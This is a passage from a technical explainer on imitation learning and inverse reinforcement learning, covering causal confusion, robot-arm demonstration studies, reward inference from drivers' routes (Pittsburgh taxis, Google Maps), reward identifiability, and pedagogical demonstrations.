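Copying can be worse than doing nothing. In one of Weihs and colleagues' examples, the learner faces four doors. The first opens with a fixed code that the learner doesn't know, and is worth 1. One of the other three, a different one each time, hides a reward of 2, and the remaining two carry a penalty of 2. A teacher who can see the reward goes straight to it. A learner that copies the teacher can't see the reward, so it picks one of those three doors at random and loses 2/3 on average. Learning from rewards afterwards is harder than if it had never copied the teacher, because it must first unlearn its habit of choosing those doors and then find the code by chance.

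Their repair, ADVISOR, trains a second policy purely to imitate the teacher, using only what the learner sees. The learner itself then trains on a mixture:

loss = w × (imitation loss) + (1 − w) × (reinforcement learning loss)

The weight w is close to 1 where the second policy reproduces the teacher's action and close to 0 where it cannot. In front of the closed doors, the second policy can do no better than even odds, so w is low and the learner can use the reward to learn to peek. Once it has peeked, it can copy the teacher. On a range of simulated tasks, this method worked better than imitation alone, reward alone, or the usual combinations of the two. However, it requires a reward, which demonstrations were meant to avoid.

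Another option is to restrict the teacher's view. In one of Weihs and colleagues' grid worlds, learners did better with teachers whose field of view was closer to their own. A person who steered a robot arm by watching only the robot's cameras would have to peek too, and a clone could learn to peek from those demonstrations.

### The brake light

A clone can also fail because its input contains too much information. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the example of a dashboard light that comes on when the driver brakes. Suppose a 1,000-frame video shows the driver braking once, for 30 frames, and the light lags the brake by one frame. The rule "brake if the light is on" is wrong only on the first frame of braking and the first frame after braking ends, so it is 99.8% accurate. But a car that followed the rule would never brake, because the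 light comes on only after the car brakes.

This is causal confusion, in which the policy relies on something that accompanies the teacher's action without causing it. Testing the clone on demonstrations kept out of training doesn't reveal the mistake, because the light accompanies braking in those demonstrations too.

To test for it, de Haan and colleagues trained clones on two simulated control tasks and three Atari games, with and without an extra input showing the previous action. Clones with the extra input needed many more demonstrations to match the others, or never matched them. In Pong, the clone with the extra input predicted the held-out demonstrations better but played worse.

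The same pattern appears in a driving study by Wang and colleagues, set in the video game Grand Theft Auto V. A network that received the car's recent path predicted the demonstrations better than one that did not. But when driving, it covered about half the distance and averaged 6.5 collisions, compared with 3.4 for the other network, though the collision counts varied widely.

The 2019 paper's fix is to train a single network to act on any subset of its inputs, by hiding a random selection of them each time, and then to find the subset that contains the real causes. The learner can ask the teacher what to do in states where the choice of subset most affects the action, or it can try the subsets out and compare total rewards. Using rewards, it found the right inputs for both control tasks within tens of trial runs. Asking the teacher also helped on those tasks and took far fewer questions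 than DAgger, but it did not work on the Atari games.

The method needs inputs that represent causes and distractions separately, such as one number for the light and another for the pedestrian. A camera image isn't divided this way, so for the games another network first had to split the image into separate features. When the researchers scrambled the inputs of one control task, the repaired clones did worse. The researchers tested the repair only in fairly simple simulations.

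Causal confusion can also combine with the imitation gap. *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (2025), which also calls causal confusion the latching problem, treats the hazard that made the driver brake as a hidden cause of both the braking and the light. If the camera cannot see the hazard, covering the light stops the clone from relying on it but provides no better signal for when to brake.

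### Robot arms in 2026

Many current robot policies are still trained first by copying demonstrated actions. Some are vision-language-action models such as π0.5, and many predict a second or more of movement at once, which gives errors fewer chances to build up.

*From 12 to 200 Demonstrations* (Cowling, 2026) compared four such policies on a low-cost arm. The arm had 30 seconds to put a green ball in a basket while ignoring two red balls. For the demonstrations, an operator moved a second arm by hand and the robot arm followed, so the recordings already contained the joint movements to copy. ACT and Diffusion Policy learned the task without earlier robot training or instructions. SmolVLA and π0.5 had already trained on data from other robots and received the task as a sentence.

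| Demonstrations | ACT | π0.5 | SmolVLA | Diffusion Policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 3% | 40% | 5% | 0% |
| 25 | 28% | 70% | 10% | 30% |
| 50 | 45% | 68% | 53% | 50% |
| 100 | 93% | 75% | 35% | 20% |
| 200 | 88% | 73% | 38% | 40% |

Earlier training clearly helped π0.5 when demonstrations were scarce. ACT's lead at 100 and 200 demonstrations could be chance, since each of those figures comes from 40 trials. Cowling also kept the number of training steps fixed, so a policy with 200 demonstrations trained on each one far less often than a policy with 12, and π0.5 may have levelled off for lack of training. The choice of which weights to retrain also made a large difference. A version of π0.5 that adjusted only 0.07% of them succeeded in 4 of 110 trials, while the version in the table, which retrained a much larger part of the network, succeeded in 130 of 200.

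More demonstrations changed how ACT failed. With 12 demonstrations, it usually closed the gripper beside the ball. With 25 or 50, it usually reached the ball but often lost its grip, and with 100 it rarely made either mistake.

In some trials, the arm never moved. The recordings began with a pause, typically of 2.8 seconds, before the operator started. Diffusion Policy copied the pause and stayed still in 106 of 110 trials. After Cowling cut the pause from the recordings, Diffusion Policy failed to start in only 15 of 150 trials (the table shows these later results). SmolVLA was trained on recordings that included the pause, and it never started in 94 of 200 trials.

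This resembles the two doors, because the operator knew when to begin and the camera image did not show it. The operator usually stayed still in the opening view, which left the view unchanged, so a clone that copied this could never start moving. This cannot be the whole explanation, since ACT and π0.5 trained on the same pauses and always started. ACT may have started because it predicts 3.3 seconds ahead, which is longer than the typical pause, but π0.5 predicts no further ahead than SmolVLA.

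### Practice after copying

A learner trained only to copy its teacher has no direct way to improve on the teacher, because its loss is lowest when it does exactly what the teacher did. In *RL-100*, Lei, Li and colleagues (2025) added practice with rewards and trained robots on eight tasks, including folding towels, unscrewing nuts and folding boxes. After imitation alone, the average success rate was 45% with ordinary camera images and 68% with three-dimensional input. Training on recordings of the robot's own attempts raised the average to 92%. After a final stage of live practice, the robots succeeded in all 1,000 test trials.

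Most versions of a policy were tested in 50 trials per task, and a policy with a true success rate of 95% would have about an 8% chance of getting through all 50 without a failure. Even so, the gain from practice is far too large to be luck. For box folding, success rose from 48% to 96% before live practice began. In a task of pushing a block into place, the robot succeeded 20 times in the time its human demonstrator took to succeed 17 times.

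The training took 804 demonstrations, recorded in about 12.5 hours, and roughly 7,000 practice attempts over 85 hours. The demonstrations gave the robot a competent start, but people told it what counted as success during practice. In every task but block pushing, a person watched and pressed a key when the robot succeeded. For block pushing, the researchers wrote a formula that scored the block's position and movement. Lei and colleagues leave cluttered and partly hidden scenes for later work.

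### Different bodies and a factory floor

A demonstrator's joint movements are of little use to a robot with different joints. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) still described moving skills from one robot body to another as "incredibly difficult". Intention-Aligned Imitation Learning, a method published in *Science Robotics* in March 2026, transfers the purpose of an action instead of the movements. According to WashU's *Robots learn by imitating other robots*, it describes the demonstrator's goals in ordinary language and uses these descriptions to adapt the behaviour of robots with other designs.

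Inferring the demonstrator's goal comes closer to recovering the hidden structure of the task than copying joint angles does, because a goal such as "put the cup on the shelf" applies to both a gripper and a five-fingered hand. But the result then depends on how the goal is described. If the demonstrator always puts a red cup on the top shelf, the goal might concern red things, cups or the top shelf, and a wrong choice would affect every robot given that goal.

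The most prominent industrial example is another vision-language-action model, which Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics 2.5* presents alongside a separate reasoning model for planning. Its training combined real demonstrations with thousands of simulated trials, which the language model Gemini 4 Argon generated from recorded scenes (Infobae, *Robots de Google hacen más de 200 tareas*, 2026). In a pilot on production lines at two Mercedes-Benz plants, humanoid robots took loose metal brackets out of bins and arranged them on trays in the order each vehicle needed. They succeeded 96% of the time (Infobae, *Google prueba robot humanoide en fábricas de Mercedes-Benz*, 2026).

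How good a 96% success rate is depends on what counts as one success. If each part counts separately, and errors are independent and uncorrected, a tray of ten parts would be completely right about two times in three. UA.News' *Google DeepMind unveils new AI version for robots* quotes DeepMind staff as saying that the remaining 4% gap will be hard to close, and that developers have to choose between the highest accuracy on particular jobs and a wide range of tasks. RL-100's perfect scores fit that view, since they came after long practice on particular tasks.

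### Goal or habit

Cowling's results show that a clone can learn an order of steps from actions alone. ACT learned to reach, grasp, carry and release without being told to or rewarded for it. But its success doesn't show whether it learned the goal of the task. Every demonstration had one green ball and two red ones, so "take the green ball" and "take the ball that differs from the others" fit the recordings equally well. A trial with two green balls and one red would distinguish the two rules. SmolVLA and π0.5 received the same sentence in every training and test trial, so they might have done equally well without understanding it. Asking them for a red ball would test this.

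In the Mercedes-Benz pilot, the robot's reasoning model followed an existing workflow, so it probably did not have to learn the order of the parts from demonstrations.

None of these robot tests deliberately gave the teacher information that the robot lacked. It would be easy to build a real version of the two doors by hiding a ball in one of two closed boxes, telling only the operator which one, and using an arm that can lift a lid to look. If the operator always went straight to the correct box, a robot trained only to copy the operator's actions should open the wrong one half the time, however many demonstrations it had.

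## Inferring what drivers value from the routes they choose

Copying actions is of little use for planning routes, because people keep asking for trips that nobody has demonstrated. But drivers make similar trade-offs on every trip. Suppose a driver takes a 12-minute route to the station with one turn instead of a 10-minute route with five. If this driver cares only about time and turns and always takes the best route, avoiding four turns is worth at least two minutes, or at least 30 seconds per turn. On another trip, the same driver takes an 11-minute route with three turns instead of a 14-minute route with one. Avoiding two turns is therefore worth at most three minutes, or at most 90 seconds per turn.

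From the routes a driver chooses, a learner can estimate how much the driver dislikes turns, even though the driver may never have quantified this, and use the estimate to plan trips between other places. The hidden information is the driver's reward function, so this is an inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) problem.

### The rewards that fit

Rudolf Kálmán studied a version of this problem in 1964 under the name inverse optimal control. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell gave it its usual form in machine learning in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000). The learner knows the states, actions and transitions of an MDP and observes a teacher who behaves optimally. It then looks for reward functions that satisfy

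Q(s, π*(s)) ≥ Q(s, a) for every state s and action a

where π* is the teacher's policy and Q is the long-run value that the candidate reward function gives to each action. Every inequality is a comparison like the one between the two routes to the station.

Many reward functions pass this test. For example, a reward of zero for everything makes every route equally good, so the driver's route is optimal. Ng and Russell therefore prefer a reward function that makes the teacher's policy beat the alternatives by as wide a margin as possible. Their method also limits the size of the rewards, because doubling every reward would otherwise double the margin, and penalises non-zero rewards to favour simple explanations (Parr, 2024, *Learning From Observing Behavior*). The resulting problem can be solved efficiently by linear programming. But the wide margin is only a rule of thumb, and a real driver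 may be nearly indifferent between two routes.

### Matching the teacher's totals

Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, showed that a learner can do as well as its teacher without finding the true reward function. Their example was motorway driving, where a driver has to keep a safe distance, stay away from the kerb and hold a reasonable speed, and may slightly prefer the middle lane. They could drive competently but did not trust themselves to specify how much each consideration should count.

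They assumed that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, R(s) = w · φ(s). Here φ(s) lists the features of a state, such as whether the car is in the middle lane, and w lists their unknown weights. The value of a policy is then w · μ(π), with

μ(π) = E[Σ γᵗ φ(sₜ)]

This is the total of each feature that the policy accumulates on average, with later steps discounted by γ. If the learner's totals equal the teacher's, the two policies have the same value for any weights.

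To find such a policy, the learner starts with an arbitrary one and computes its totals. It looks for the weights under which the teacher beats that policy by the widest margin, then computes the best policy for those weights. It repeats these steps, each time looking for weights under which the teacher beats every policy found so far, and stops when no weights give the teacher more than a small advantage. The learner can then mix the policies it has found, choosing one at random at the start of each trip, so that its average totals come close to the teacher's. Abbeel and Ng proved that the number of demonstrations needed depends on the number of features, not the number of states.

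The guarantee depends on the list of features. Suppose the only feature is speed, and the teacher always drives at 60. A learner that drives at 40 on half its trips and at 80 on the other half has the same average speed, although most drivers would consider both speeds worse. The reward would need a feature such as "distance from a safe speed" to rule this out. Abbeel and Ng proved that the learner's shortfall stays small if the features can describe the true reward with little error.

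### A probability for every reward

Both methods have difficulty with an inconsistent driver. If the driver takes the 12-minute route to the station on most days and the 10-minute route on others, both choices are optimal only if avoiding a turn is worth exactly 30 seconds of extra driving. Ramachandran and Amir, in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2007), instead calculate a probability for each possible reward function. They start with a prior and update it by Bayes' rule, using the Boltzmann-rational formula to model the teacher.

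Suppose the driver dislikes each turn as much as either a quarter of a minute or a full minute of extra driving, with equal prior probability, and the temperature λ is one minute. In the first case, the 12-minute route is worse by one minute overall, and the driver takes it with probability 0.27. In the second case, it is better by two minutes, and the probability is 0.88. Seeing the driver take this route once raises the learner's belief in the second case from 0.5 to 0.77, and seeing it three times raises it to 0.97. This is the same calculation as for the pointing finger, with two possible rewards in place of the two cups.

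### Maximum entropy, step by step

The most influential method for routes is from *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008). It keeps the requirement that the learner's feature totals match the teacher's. Many mixtures of routes satisfy this requirement, so the method chooses the one with the highest entropy, meaning the most evenly spread. Any other mixture would favour some routes without justification from the totals.

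The resulting probability of a route ζ is

P(ζ) = exp(θ · f_ζ) / Z

where f_ζ lists the route's feature totals, such as its minutes and turns, θ lists the weights, and Z is the sum of exp(θ · f) over all possible routes. Routes with equal reward have equal probability, and a better route is exponentially more likely.

The learner now looks for the weights that make the observed routes most probable. For one observed route, the logarithm of its probability is

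log P = θ · f_observed − log Z

Raising a weight a little changes the first term by the observed total of that feature. It changes log Z by (1/Z) Σ exp(θ · f_ζ) f_ζ, which equals Σ P(ζ) f_ζ, the total that the model predicts on average. The gradient is therefore

f_observed − Σ P(ζ) f_ζ

If drivers make fewer turns than the model predicts, the gradient for the turn weight is negative, so the learner lowers that weight. Learning stops when the observed and predicted totals agree.

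Suppose the driver takes the 12-minute route to the station on eight trips out of ten, averaging 1.8 turns per trip. The learner starts with a weight of −1 for each minute and 0 for each turn. With these weights, it expects the driver to take the 12-minute route only 12% of the time and to make 4.5 turns per trip. The gradient for turns is 1.8 − 4.5 = −2.7, so the learner lowers the weight for turns. If it keeps the weight for minutes fixed, the weight for turns ends at about −0.85. The model then predicts the 12-minute route 80% of the time, and each turn counts against a route as much as 51 seconds of driving.

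Two routes cannot determine both weights, so the learner had to hold one fixed. Weights of −0.5 for a minute and −0.60 for a turn would fit equally well, and would make a turn as bad as 72 seconds of travel. Trips with different combinations of minutes and turns can determine both weights.

A real city has too many routes to list, so the algorithm works through the road network twice. The backward pass starts at the destination and, for each road segment, adds up exp(reward) over all routes from there to the destination, using the sums it has already computed for neighbouring segments. At each junction, an option's share of the sum is the probability that the driver takes it. The forward pass starts at the origin and uses these probabilities to split the expected traffic at every junction. Multiplying the traffic on each segment by the segment's features and adding up the results gives the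 predicted totals.

The sums can become infinite, because a driver could in principle circle the block forever. If every junction offered two ways to continue and each segment lowered a route's reward by c, all the routes with n segments would together contribute (2e⁻ᶜ)ⁿ to the sum. This contribution shrinks as n grows only if c is greater than about 0.69. If c is smaller, the number of routes grows faster with n than each route's term shrinks.

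Assuming that drivers choose between whole routes also gives different predictions from assuming that they choose at each junction, as the Bayesian method does. Ziebart and colleagues describe three equally good routes, two of which share their first stretch. Their model gives each route a probability of one third. A driver who chooses at each junction takes the separate route half the time and each of the others a quarter of the time, and these probabilities can change on the return trip. They count this as a flaw in the junction model. However, if the two overlapping routes differ only in which side of a small square they pass, most people would think of them as one route, and one half may be the better prediction for the separate route.

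### Taxi drivers in Pittsburgh

Ziebart and colleagues tested their method on 12 weeks of GPS records from 25 Yellow Cab drivers in Pittsburgh, covering more than 3,000 hours and 100,000 miles. They matched the records to a network of over 300,000 road segments and divided them into about 13,000 trips. They discarded roughly 30% of the trips as too short, too circular or too noisy, trained on a fifth of the rest, and tested on the remaining 7,403.

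The model represented each route by 22 totals, such as miles on each type of road and the number of hard left turns. It learned one set of weights for all the drivers, including a fixed penalty of 1.4 seconds per segment, which counts against routes made up of many short roads. The researchers gave the model the start and end of each test trip and compared its most likely route with the one the driver took. They also tested maximum-margin planning, which looks for weights that make the driver's route score better than the alternatives by a margin.

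| Model | Average share of distance matched | Trips matched for at least 90% of their distance |
|---|---|---|
| Fastest route, from road speeds | 72.4% | 43.1% |
| Maximum-margin planning | 75.3% | 46.6% |
| Choice at each junction, lowest-cost route | 77.7% | 50.8% |
| Maximum entropy | 78.8% | 53.0% |

The result of nearly 80% is therefore an average share of distance, not the share of routes predicted correctly. On the stricter measure, the model came close to the driver's whole route on just over half the trips. Assuming that every driver takes the fastest route matched 72% of the distance, partly because many trips in a city have few sensible routes. The maximum entropy model did clearly improve on the junction model in the probability it gave the drivers' actual routes, which was nearly three times as high on average (a geometric mean).

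Once the learner knows the reward, it can use the same model to infer a hidden state, the driver's destination. A driver who passes the airport exit is probably not going to the airport, because the rest of the trip would be needlessly long. For each possible destination, the learner compares the routes still available with those available at the start, and applies Bayes' rule. Ziebart and colleagues suggest using this inference to warn drivers about traffic ahead without asking where they are going.

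### Google Maps

*Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (2023) applied the idea to the worldwide road network, which has about 200 million states. A reward function is much more practical here than a policy, because one set of road rewards works for every destination, whereas a policy needs separate instructions on every road for each one. Google can compute the rewards in advance, store them, and find the best route on request with an ordinary fast search.

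The researchers trained on 110 million trips from a two-week period and separated the training and test sets by date. The average drive was 9.7 km long and crossed about 100 road segments. The full reward model has 360 million parameters, most of which are separate adjustments for individual connections between road segments. A small neural network supplies the rest of the reward from features such as expected travel time, distance, surface and speed limit. Separate models cover different regions, and a model trained in one region does worse in another. Training the worldwide model took the equivalent of one graphics processor running for 1.4 years.

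Their algorithm assumes that a driver considers all possible routes for the next H steps and only the single best route after that. It reduces to maximum-margin planning when H = 0, Bayesian IRL when H = 1, and maximum entropy IRL when H has no limit. With H = 10, it produced the most accurate routes and trained 70% faster than maximum entropy IRL. The researchers suggest that people may plan similarly, considering many options nearby and only a rough plan further ahead.

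The paper reports a 16–24% improvement in route quality. The researchers counted a route as correct only if it exactly matched the driver's entire route. The baseline was Google's travel-time estimates plus hand-tuned penalties for things like U-turns and unpaved roads. For driving worldwide, exact matches rose from 42.8% to 49.6% of trips, a relative gain of 16%. For mopeds and scooters, they rose from 44.8% to 55.6%, a relative gain of about 24%. The abstract describes both gains as global, but the figure for two-wheelers comes from nine test cities.

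The adjustments for individual connections produced the largest gain, and the new algorithm added little. In the nine cities, the hand-tuned system matched 42.7% of drives. Learned weights on the road features raised this to 45.5%, a reward for each connection raised it to 49.3%, and the full model reached 50.3%. The older maximum entropy method reached 50.1% with the same full reward model.

An exact match is also an imperfect measure of quality. The trips came from people using the app's navigation mode, so many were probably following a route Google Maps had suggested. If so, a match partly shows that the new system agrees with the old one. The researchers did not report whether drivers arrived sooner or liked the new routes better.

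Some of the rewards the model learned correct for errors in the map. In Nottingham, the map wrongly marked a road as private because of a gate that is never closed, and the system sent drivers on a long, narrow detour. Drivers kept using the road, so the model gave the gated segment a large positive adjustment. This produced better routes, but the adjustment compensated for an error in the learner's world model and did not reflect a preference for driving through the gate.

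### Why behaviour does not fix the reward

Even with a correct map and unlimited trips to observe, many reward functions would still fit the routes drivers choose. Suppose a driver at a junction can go left to a place L, for a reward of 1, or right to a place R, for a reward of 0. Leaving either place gives a reward of 0 and ends the trip, and rewards are not discounted. The driver prefers left because its total reward is 1, compared with 0 for right.

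A learner could explain the same behaviour with a second set of rewards, which gives 1 for going left, 2 for going right and −2 for leaving R.

| | True rewards | Second set |
|---|---|---|
| Going left | 1 | 1 |
| Going right | 0 | 2 |
| Leaving L | 0 | 0 |
| Leaving R | 0 | −2 |
| Total for left | 1 | 1 |
| Total for right | 0 | 0 |
| Total for right if it leads to L | 0 | 2 |

Each route has the same total in both sets, so no number of trips through this junction can distinguish the sets. This is true even for a noisy driver. With a temperature of 1, both sets predict that the driver goes left 73% of the time.

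Then roadworks change the junction so that the right-hand road also leads to L. The driver still prefers left. But going right no longer includes leaving R, so a learner with the second set of rewards now calculates a total of 2 for that route and wrongly sends the driver right.

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) gives the general rule. A learner can pick any number c(s) for each state and change the rewards to

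R′(s, a) = R(s, a) + c(s) − γ E[c(s′)]

where s′ is the next state, without changing the behaviour that the rewards predict. In the junction example, γ is 1, c(R) is −2, and c is 0 everywhere else. Along any route, each c that one step subtracts comes back in the next step, so only the values at the start and the end remain, and those are the same for every route between the same two places.

The same thing can happen in a whole city. Suppose a learner counts every road into the market square as two minutes longer and every road out of it as two minutes shorter. Routes through the square keep the same total. Every route that ends there becomes two minutes longer and every route that starts there two minutes shorter, so nobody's best route changes. Learning a separate reward for each connection, as the Google Maps system does, allows this kind of error, and the trips cannot correct it. The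 system settles on one answer by starting from hand-tuned values and penalising large adjustments. The Pittsburgh model had much less freedom because it computed every reward from the same 22 weights.

This ambiguity is often harmless. The 2025 paper proves that all reward functions in such a family rank policies identically as long as the transitions and the discount factor stay the same. The learner can even use the logarithm of each action's probability under a clone's policy as the reward. This reward fits the behaviour perfectly and is good enough for comparing policies on the same roads, but it doesn't explain why drivers choose those roads. The exact reward matters when the roads change or when someone wants to interpret it as a description of what drivers value.

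### Three ways to narrow it down, and what they cost

One remedy is to fix the reward of one action, the "anchor", in every state. If the learner knows that leaving L or R has a reward of 0, it can rule out the second set of rewards. Economists often set the reward for doing nothing to 0 for this purpose. The 2025 paper extends the method to other kinds of prior knowledge, such as the average reward of the actions in each state. But the learner has to get this knowledge from something other than the teacher's behaviour, and it can't use that behaviour to detect a mistake in the knowledge. If the learner had wrongly assumed that leaving R has a reward of −2, it would have arrived at the second set. The standard method also needs the teacher to take the anchor action often enough for the learner to estimate how likely it is.

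The learner can also watch the same teacher in a second environment. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, proved that observing the teacher in two sufficiently different environments, or under two different discount factors, can resolve the ambiguity. After the roadworks, the driver should still go left 73% of the time under the true rewards, but only 27% under the second set. A few trips would usually show which is right. The error would also show if the driver were more impatient. With a discount factor of 0.25, going right is worth 2 − 0.5 = 1.5 under the second set, more than the 1 for going left, while going left is still worth more under the true rewards.

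The two environments must differ in a relevant way, since the learner would learn nothing from a repainted junction. The teacher must also have the same reward function in both, but a driver may have a different one on holiday than on the way to work. Varying the discount factor is even harder with people, because an observer cannot simply set how patient a driver is.

Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, let the learner choose the environments in which the teacher demonstrates. The learner first tries each environment in turn to get a rough estimate of the reward. It then asks for demonstrations where they would reveal most about the parts of the reward that are still uncertain and that affect behaviour in the environments of interest. At the junction, it would choose the layout with the roadworks, because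 demonstrations in the original layout cannot distinguish between the two sets of rewards.

In their experiments, this method needed up to five times fewer demonstrations than the alternatives to learn an equally transferable reward. They also proved that the loss from using the learned reward shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the number of rounds of demonstrations, regardless of how many environments the learner can choose from. The proof assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of known features and that the learner knows the teacher's temperature. A wrong temperature adds an error that grows with how far the teacher is from optimal. The method also requires environments that someone can easily rearrange. Researchers can change the weight of an object in a robotics laboratory or the road surface in a driving simulator, but they can't practically reroute a city's traffic to learn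 one driver's preferences.

When no second environment is available, the learner must still pick one of the rewards that fit. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, propose averaging a limited set of them. They point out that treating all rewards between −1 and 1 as equally likely makes some policies more likely than others before the learner has seen any data, even though the assumption seems neutral. Their average avoids that bias, but it is still a compromise, because the data cannot show which of the rewards is correct.

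More teachers can help too. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, assume that the learner knows a limit on how far each demonstrator falls short of the best possible behaviour. The learner keeps only the rewards under which every demonstrator is within their limit, so a new demonstrator can shrink the set of possible rewards but never enlarge it. However, a reward that is the same everywhere always stays in the set, because it makes all behaviour equally good.

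### Learning by trying to pass for the teacher

Adversarial methods train a classifier to distinguish the teacher's behaviour from the learner's, while training the learner with rewards for behaviour that the classifier labels as the teacher's. These methods don't require anyone to list the features by hand and can work well for imitation, though training is sometimes unstable.

The recovered reward does not usually transfer to a changed environment. According to the 2025 paper on reward recovery, adversarial IRL needs strong conditions to recover the true reward, such as that the reward depends only on the state and that each action has a certain result. These conditions exclude the second set of rewards at the junction, but they can also exclude the true reward. A learner that can assign rewards only to places can explain the driver's choice by giving L a reward of 1. After the roadworks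 both roads lead to L, so this learner concludes that the driver no longer has a preference between them. But the driver liked the left-hand road itself and still prefers it.

### Economists and the same problem

Economists have worked on this problem under the name dynamic discrete choice. They use the same Boltzmann-rational formula as IRL researchers and, as Rawat and Rust explain, have the same difficulty identifying the reward. IRL researchers mostly want to train an agent that behaves well, while economists usually want to predict what people would do under an untried policy and whether it would leave them better off.

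Rawat and Rust's example is Denmark, which has long had one of the world's highest taxes on new cars. The tax had changed so little that past data could not show directly what a lower one would do. So Gillingham and colleagues (2022) estimated what car owners value from how they bought, kept and traded cars under the existing tax, then simulated the market under other rates. They found that combining a lower tax on new cars with a higher tax on petrol could make most Danes better off, raise more revenue from cars and reduce carbon dioxide emissions.

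How much such a prediction depends on finding the exact reward varies with what the policy changes. Suppose the city charges a toll of 2, in the same units as the rewards, for going left at the junction. With the toll, the true rewards and the second set both total −1 for left and 0 for right, so both correctly predict that the driver will switch. A toll only adds a known amount to one action, but the two sets disagree about roadworks, which change where an action leads. The Danish simulation had to account for more than a change in price, because a different tax also changes how people trade used cars and what those cars are worth later.

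## Showing a task instead of just doing it

The taxi drivers in Pittsburgh chose routes to reach a destination, not to reveal what they valued. People often behave differently when they know a learner is watching. A cook teaching a beginner, for example, may deliberately wash their hands in full view after touching raw chicken, so that the beginner learns to keep raw chicken away from other food. This is a pedagogical demonstration, which the teacher chooses for what an observer will infer from it. *Showing versus doing* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2016) modelled how such demonstrations should differ from ordinary behaviour and tested whether people's demonstrations differ in that way.

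### From doing to showing in three steps

Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, give an example small enough to work through by hand. A robot knows that walking on the pavement is always acceptable, and it watches a person walk to a goal to try to learn whether walking on the grass is acceptable too. The pavement and grass routes are otherwise equally good.

The model starts with how someone acts when only doing the task. Ho and colleagues use the Boltzmann-rational formula for the probability of each action and multiply these probabilities along the path j to get P_doing(j | R). The person takes each route half the time if the grass is fine, and always takes the pavement if the grass is off limits (ignoring mistakes).

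The observer then uses Bayes' rule, as in Bayesian IRL, to get P_observing(R | j), the probability of each reward function R given the path j. If the person walks on the grass, the observer knows that the grass is fine to walk on. If the person takes the pavement, the probability that the grass is fine falls from an initial 1/2 to 0.25 / (0.25 + 0.5) = 1/3.

Finally, the teacher picks a path according to how strongly it would lead this observer to the truth:

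P_showing(j | R) = P_observing(R | j)^α / Σ P_observing(R | j′)^α

The sum runs over all the paths j′ that the teacher considers, and α sets how strongly the teacher favours informative ones. When the grass is fine, an observer who sees the teacher walk on it believes the truth with probability 1, but one who sees the teacher take the pavement believes it with probability only 1/3. The teacher therefore favours the grass even though it is no quicker. With α = 1, the teacher walks on the grass with probability 1 / (1 + 1/3) = 0.75, and with α = 2 this rises to 0.9.

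The same reasoning applies to choosing examples of a concept, which have to fit the right concept and also rule out the wrong ones. Ho and colleagues compare {2, 2, 2} and {2, 18, 202} as examples of even numbers. Someone drawing even numbers at random, with repeats, is as likely to draw 2, 2, 2 as 2, 18, 202. But suppose a learner thinks the concept is either "even numbers up to 1,000" or "the number 2", with equal probability. After seeing 2, 2, 2, the learner gives "even numbers" a probability of about one in 125 million, because "the number 2" always produces that sequence. Seeing 2, 18, 202 instead would make the learner certain that the concept is "even numbers".

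A literal learner assumes that the person is only doing the task, while a pragmatic learner assumes that the person is showing it and so applies Bayes' rule to P_showing. If α = 2 and the person takes the pavement, the pragmatic learner infers a probability of 0.1 / (0.1 + 1) = 0.09 that the grass is fine, compared with 1/3 for the literal learner. The pragmatic learner's estimate is lower because a teacher would probably have used the grass if it were fine. The teacher could then take this stronger inference into account, and the learner could adjust in turn, indefinitely, but a few rounds are usually enough for these models to predict what people do.

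### What people do when they are showing

In their first experiment, Ho and colleagues recruited 60 people to move around a grid with three possible goals. They told each participant which goal held the reward. One group earned a bonus for reaching it, and the other earned a bonus based on how well a partner did after seeing their path.

Reaching a goal reveals it, but the route can reveal it sooner. One goal lay up and to the right of the start. Going up first was less ambiguous than going right first, which would also have suited a different goal in the lower right. For the two goals where the model predicted a difference, people who were showing took the less ambiguous path 1.82 times out of 3 on average, compared with 1.05 for people who were doing.

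The model predicted no difference between showing and doing for the remaining goal, but people who were showing swerved more on the way there. They changed direction more than once on an average of 0.83 trials, compared with 0.26 for those just doing the task. Ho and colleagues suggest that swerving signals an intention to head straight for the goal. They looked for the difference in swerving only after seeing the data, so it needs to be tested in a new experiment.

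The second experiment, also with 60 recruits, was about rewards that a learner could apply elsewhere. The grid had orange, purple and cyan tiles, and each colour was either safe or carried a 2-point penalty for stepping on it, giving eight possible reward functions. Participants knew which colours were safe. Those who were showing the task also knew that a partner would learn from watching their path and then use that knowledge on a different grid.

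An efficient path may cross only one safe colour, or none, and so reveal little about the others. People who were showing the task visited a greater variety of safe colours and stayed on coloured tiles even when white ones, which were always safe, were available. They also looped back and forth where two safe colours met. On average, they returned to a previously visited square 1.38 times, compared with 0.10 times for people who were just doing the task. Extra steps on safe tiles carried no penalty, and the two groups won about the same number of points.

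Ho and colleagues then gave the paths to a standard IRL algorithm, which assumes that the demonstrator is only doing the task. The reward weights it learned were closer to the true ones when the demonstrator was showing the task than when they were just doing it. The paper gives the size of this gain only in a chart, and the text reports no number or significance test. Still, the result suggests that a literal learner can benefit from teaching even when it doesn't recognize it as teaching.

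### Planning for the task and the observer

The 2016 teacher chooses whole paths purely by what an observer would infer. Real teachers also want to get the task done. Ho, Cushman and colleagues (2020), in *Communication in Action*, therefore gave the teacher two kinds of goal, one about the world and one about the observer's beliefs, and had it plan for both at once. Milli and Dragan use an earlier version of this model, in which each step earns the teacher

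r′ = r + κ (b_after − b_before)

Here r is the ordinary reward, b is a literal observer's belief in the true reward function, and κ is how much the teacher cares about informing the observer. If κ is 10, a step that raises the belief from 0.5 to 0.9 is worth 4 points, so the teacher would accept a penalty of up to that amount to take it.

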